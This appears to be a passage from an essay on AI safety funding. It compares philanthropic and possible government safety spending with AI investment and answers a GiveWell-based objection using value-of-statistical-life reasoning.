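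Survey questions about AI risk have so far not included a price for reducing it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. A study described in PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* asked whether people would support devoting a "massive" portion of the national budget to a threat such as unregulated AI, but did not name a sum. A more useful survey would ask whether people would pay a specific tax for a specific reduction in AI risk.

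### Current spending on AI safety

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is small but growing fast. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The figures for all funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but these totals count some grants twice and include several estimates. They also leave out government programmes and what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which may be substantial.

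AI investment is hundreds of times larger. According to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), $581 billion of this year's total goes to the United States. The bank expects US investment to rise from 1.8% of GDP to 2.8% in 2028.

| Spending in a year | Amount | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US asteroid defence, 2025 | $0.3 billion | 0.001% of US GDP |
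| AI safety philanthropy, 2026 (expected) | $1.8 billion | 0.0015% of world GDP |
| 1% of US GDP | $310 billion | 1% of US GDP |
| AI investment in the US, 2026 | $581 billion | 1.8% of US GDP |
| AI investment worldwide, 2026 | $1 trillion | 0.9% of world GDP |

Philanthropists give about $1.80 to AI safety for every $1,000 invested in AI. If the US spent 1% of its GDP on safety, that would be more than half as much as the country invests in AI.

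The forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (factors of ten) put worldwide safety spending in 2024 at slightly over $100 million and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. That comparison is out of date. The $1.8 billion expected for 2026 is about 1/170 of $310 billion, and Coefficient Giving alone spent more than $100 million in 2024.

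It is unclear whether anyone could spend $310 billion well. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its growth, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, for a new organisation doing alignment research. 1% of US GDP would pay for almost 2,000 grants of that size every year. The rapid growth shows that a few rich donors have become more worried or found more to fund, but it isn't evidence of what the public would pay.

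### Would the money save more lives in global health?

A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* objected that charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries, save a life for about $5,000. That is 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation, and the charities are much more certain to save lives.

To compare spending on AI safety with spending on global health, we need the cost of preventing a death through each. The factor of 2,000 instead compares the $10 million value of a life with the $5,000 cost of preventing a death through global health. At Jones's assumed effectiveness, spending $100 billion on AI safety prevents about 90,000 deaths worldwide on average, or one for every $1.1 million. At the effectiveness Shulman and Thornley assume for their programme, the same amount prevents two million, or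 one for every $50,000. In both cases, global health spending prevents more deaths per dollar if only people alive today count.

Spending $100 billion on AI safety would match the $5,000 per life saved in global health if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. The $1.8 billion that donors are expected to give in 2026 would need to lower the risk by only about 0.0045 percentage points, which someone who believes in a 10% risk may well find plausible.

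The $5,000 figure doesn't hold at the scale of government budgets, because the cheap opportunities to save lives would run out long before spending reached $310 billion a year. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports grants of $418 million in 2025, which GiveWell expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. At $5,000 a life, $310 billion would save 62 million people a year, about as many as die annually from all causes.

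The objection also overlooks that the VSL measures what people will pay for their own safety. An American who pays extra for a car with better brakes is buying that safety, even though giving the money to GiveWell could save more lives. Governments use the VSL to decide how much of their citizens' money to spend on protecting those citizens. A government that rejected every safety measure costing more than $5,000 per life would have to abandon most of its road safety rules. For a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed sum, though, the commenter's question is the right one, and Americans' high willingness to pay doesn't answer it.
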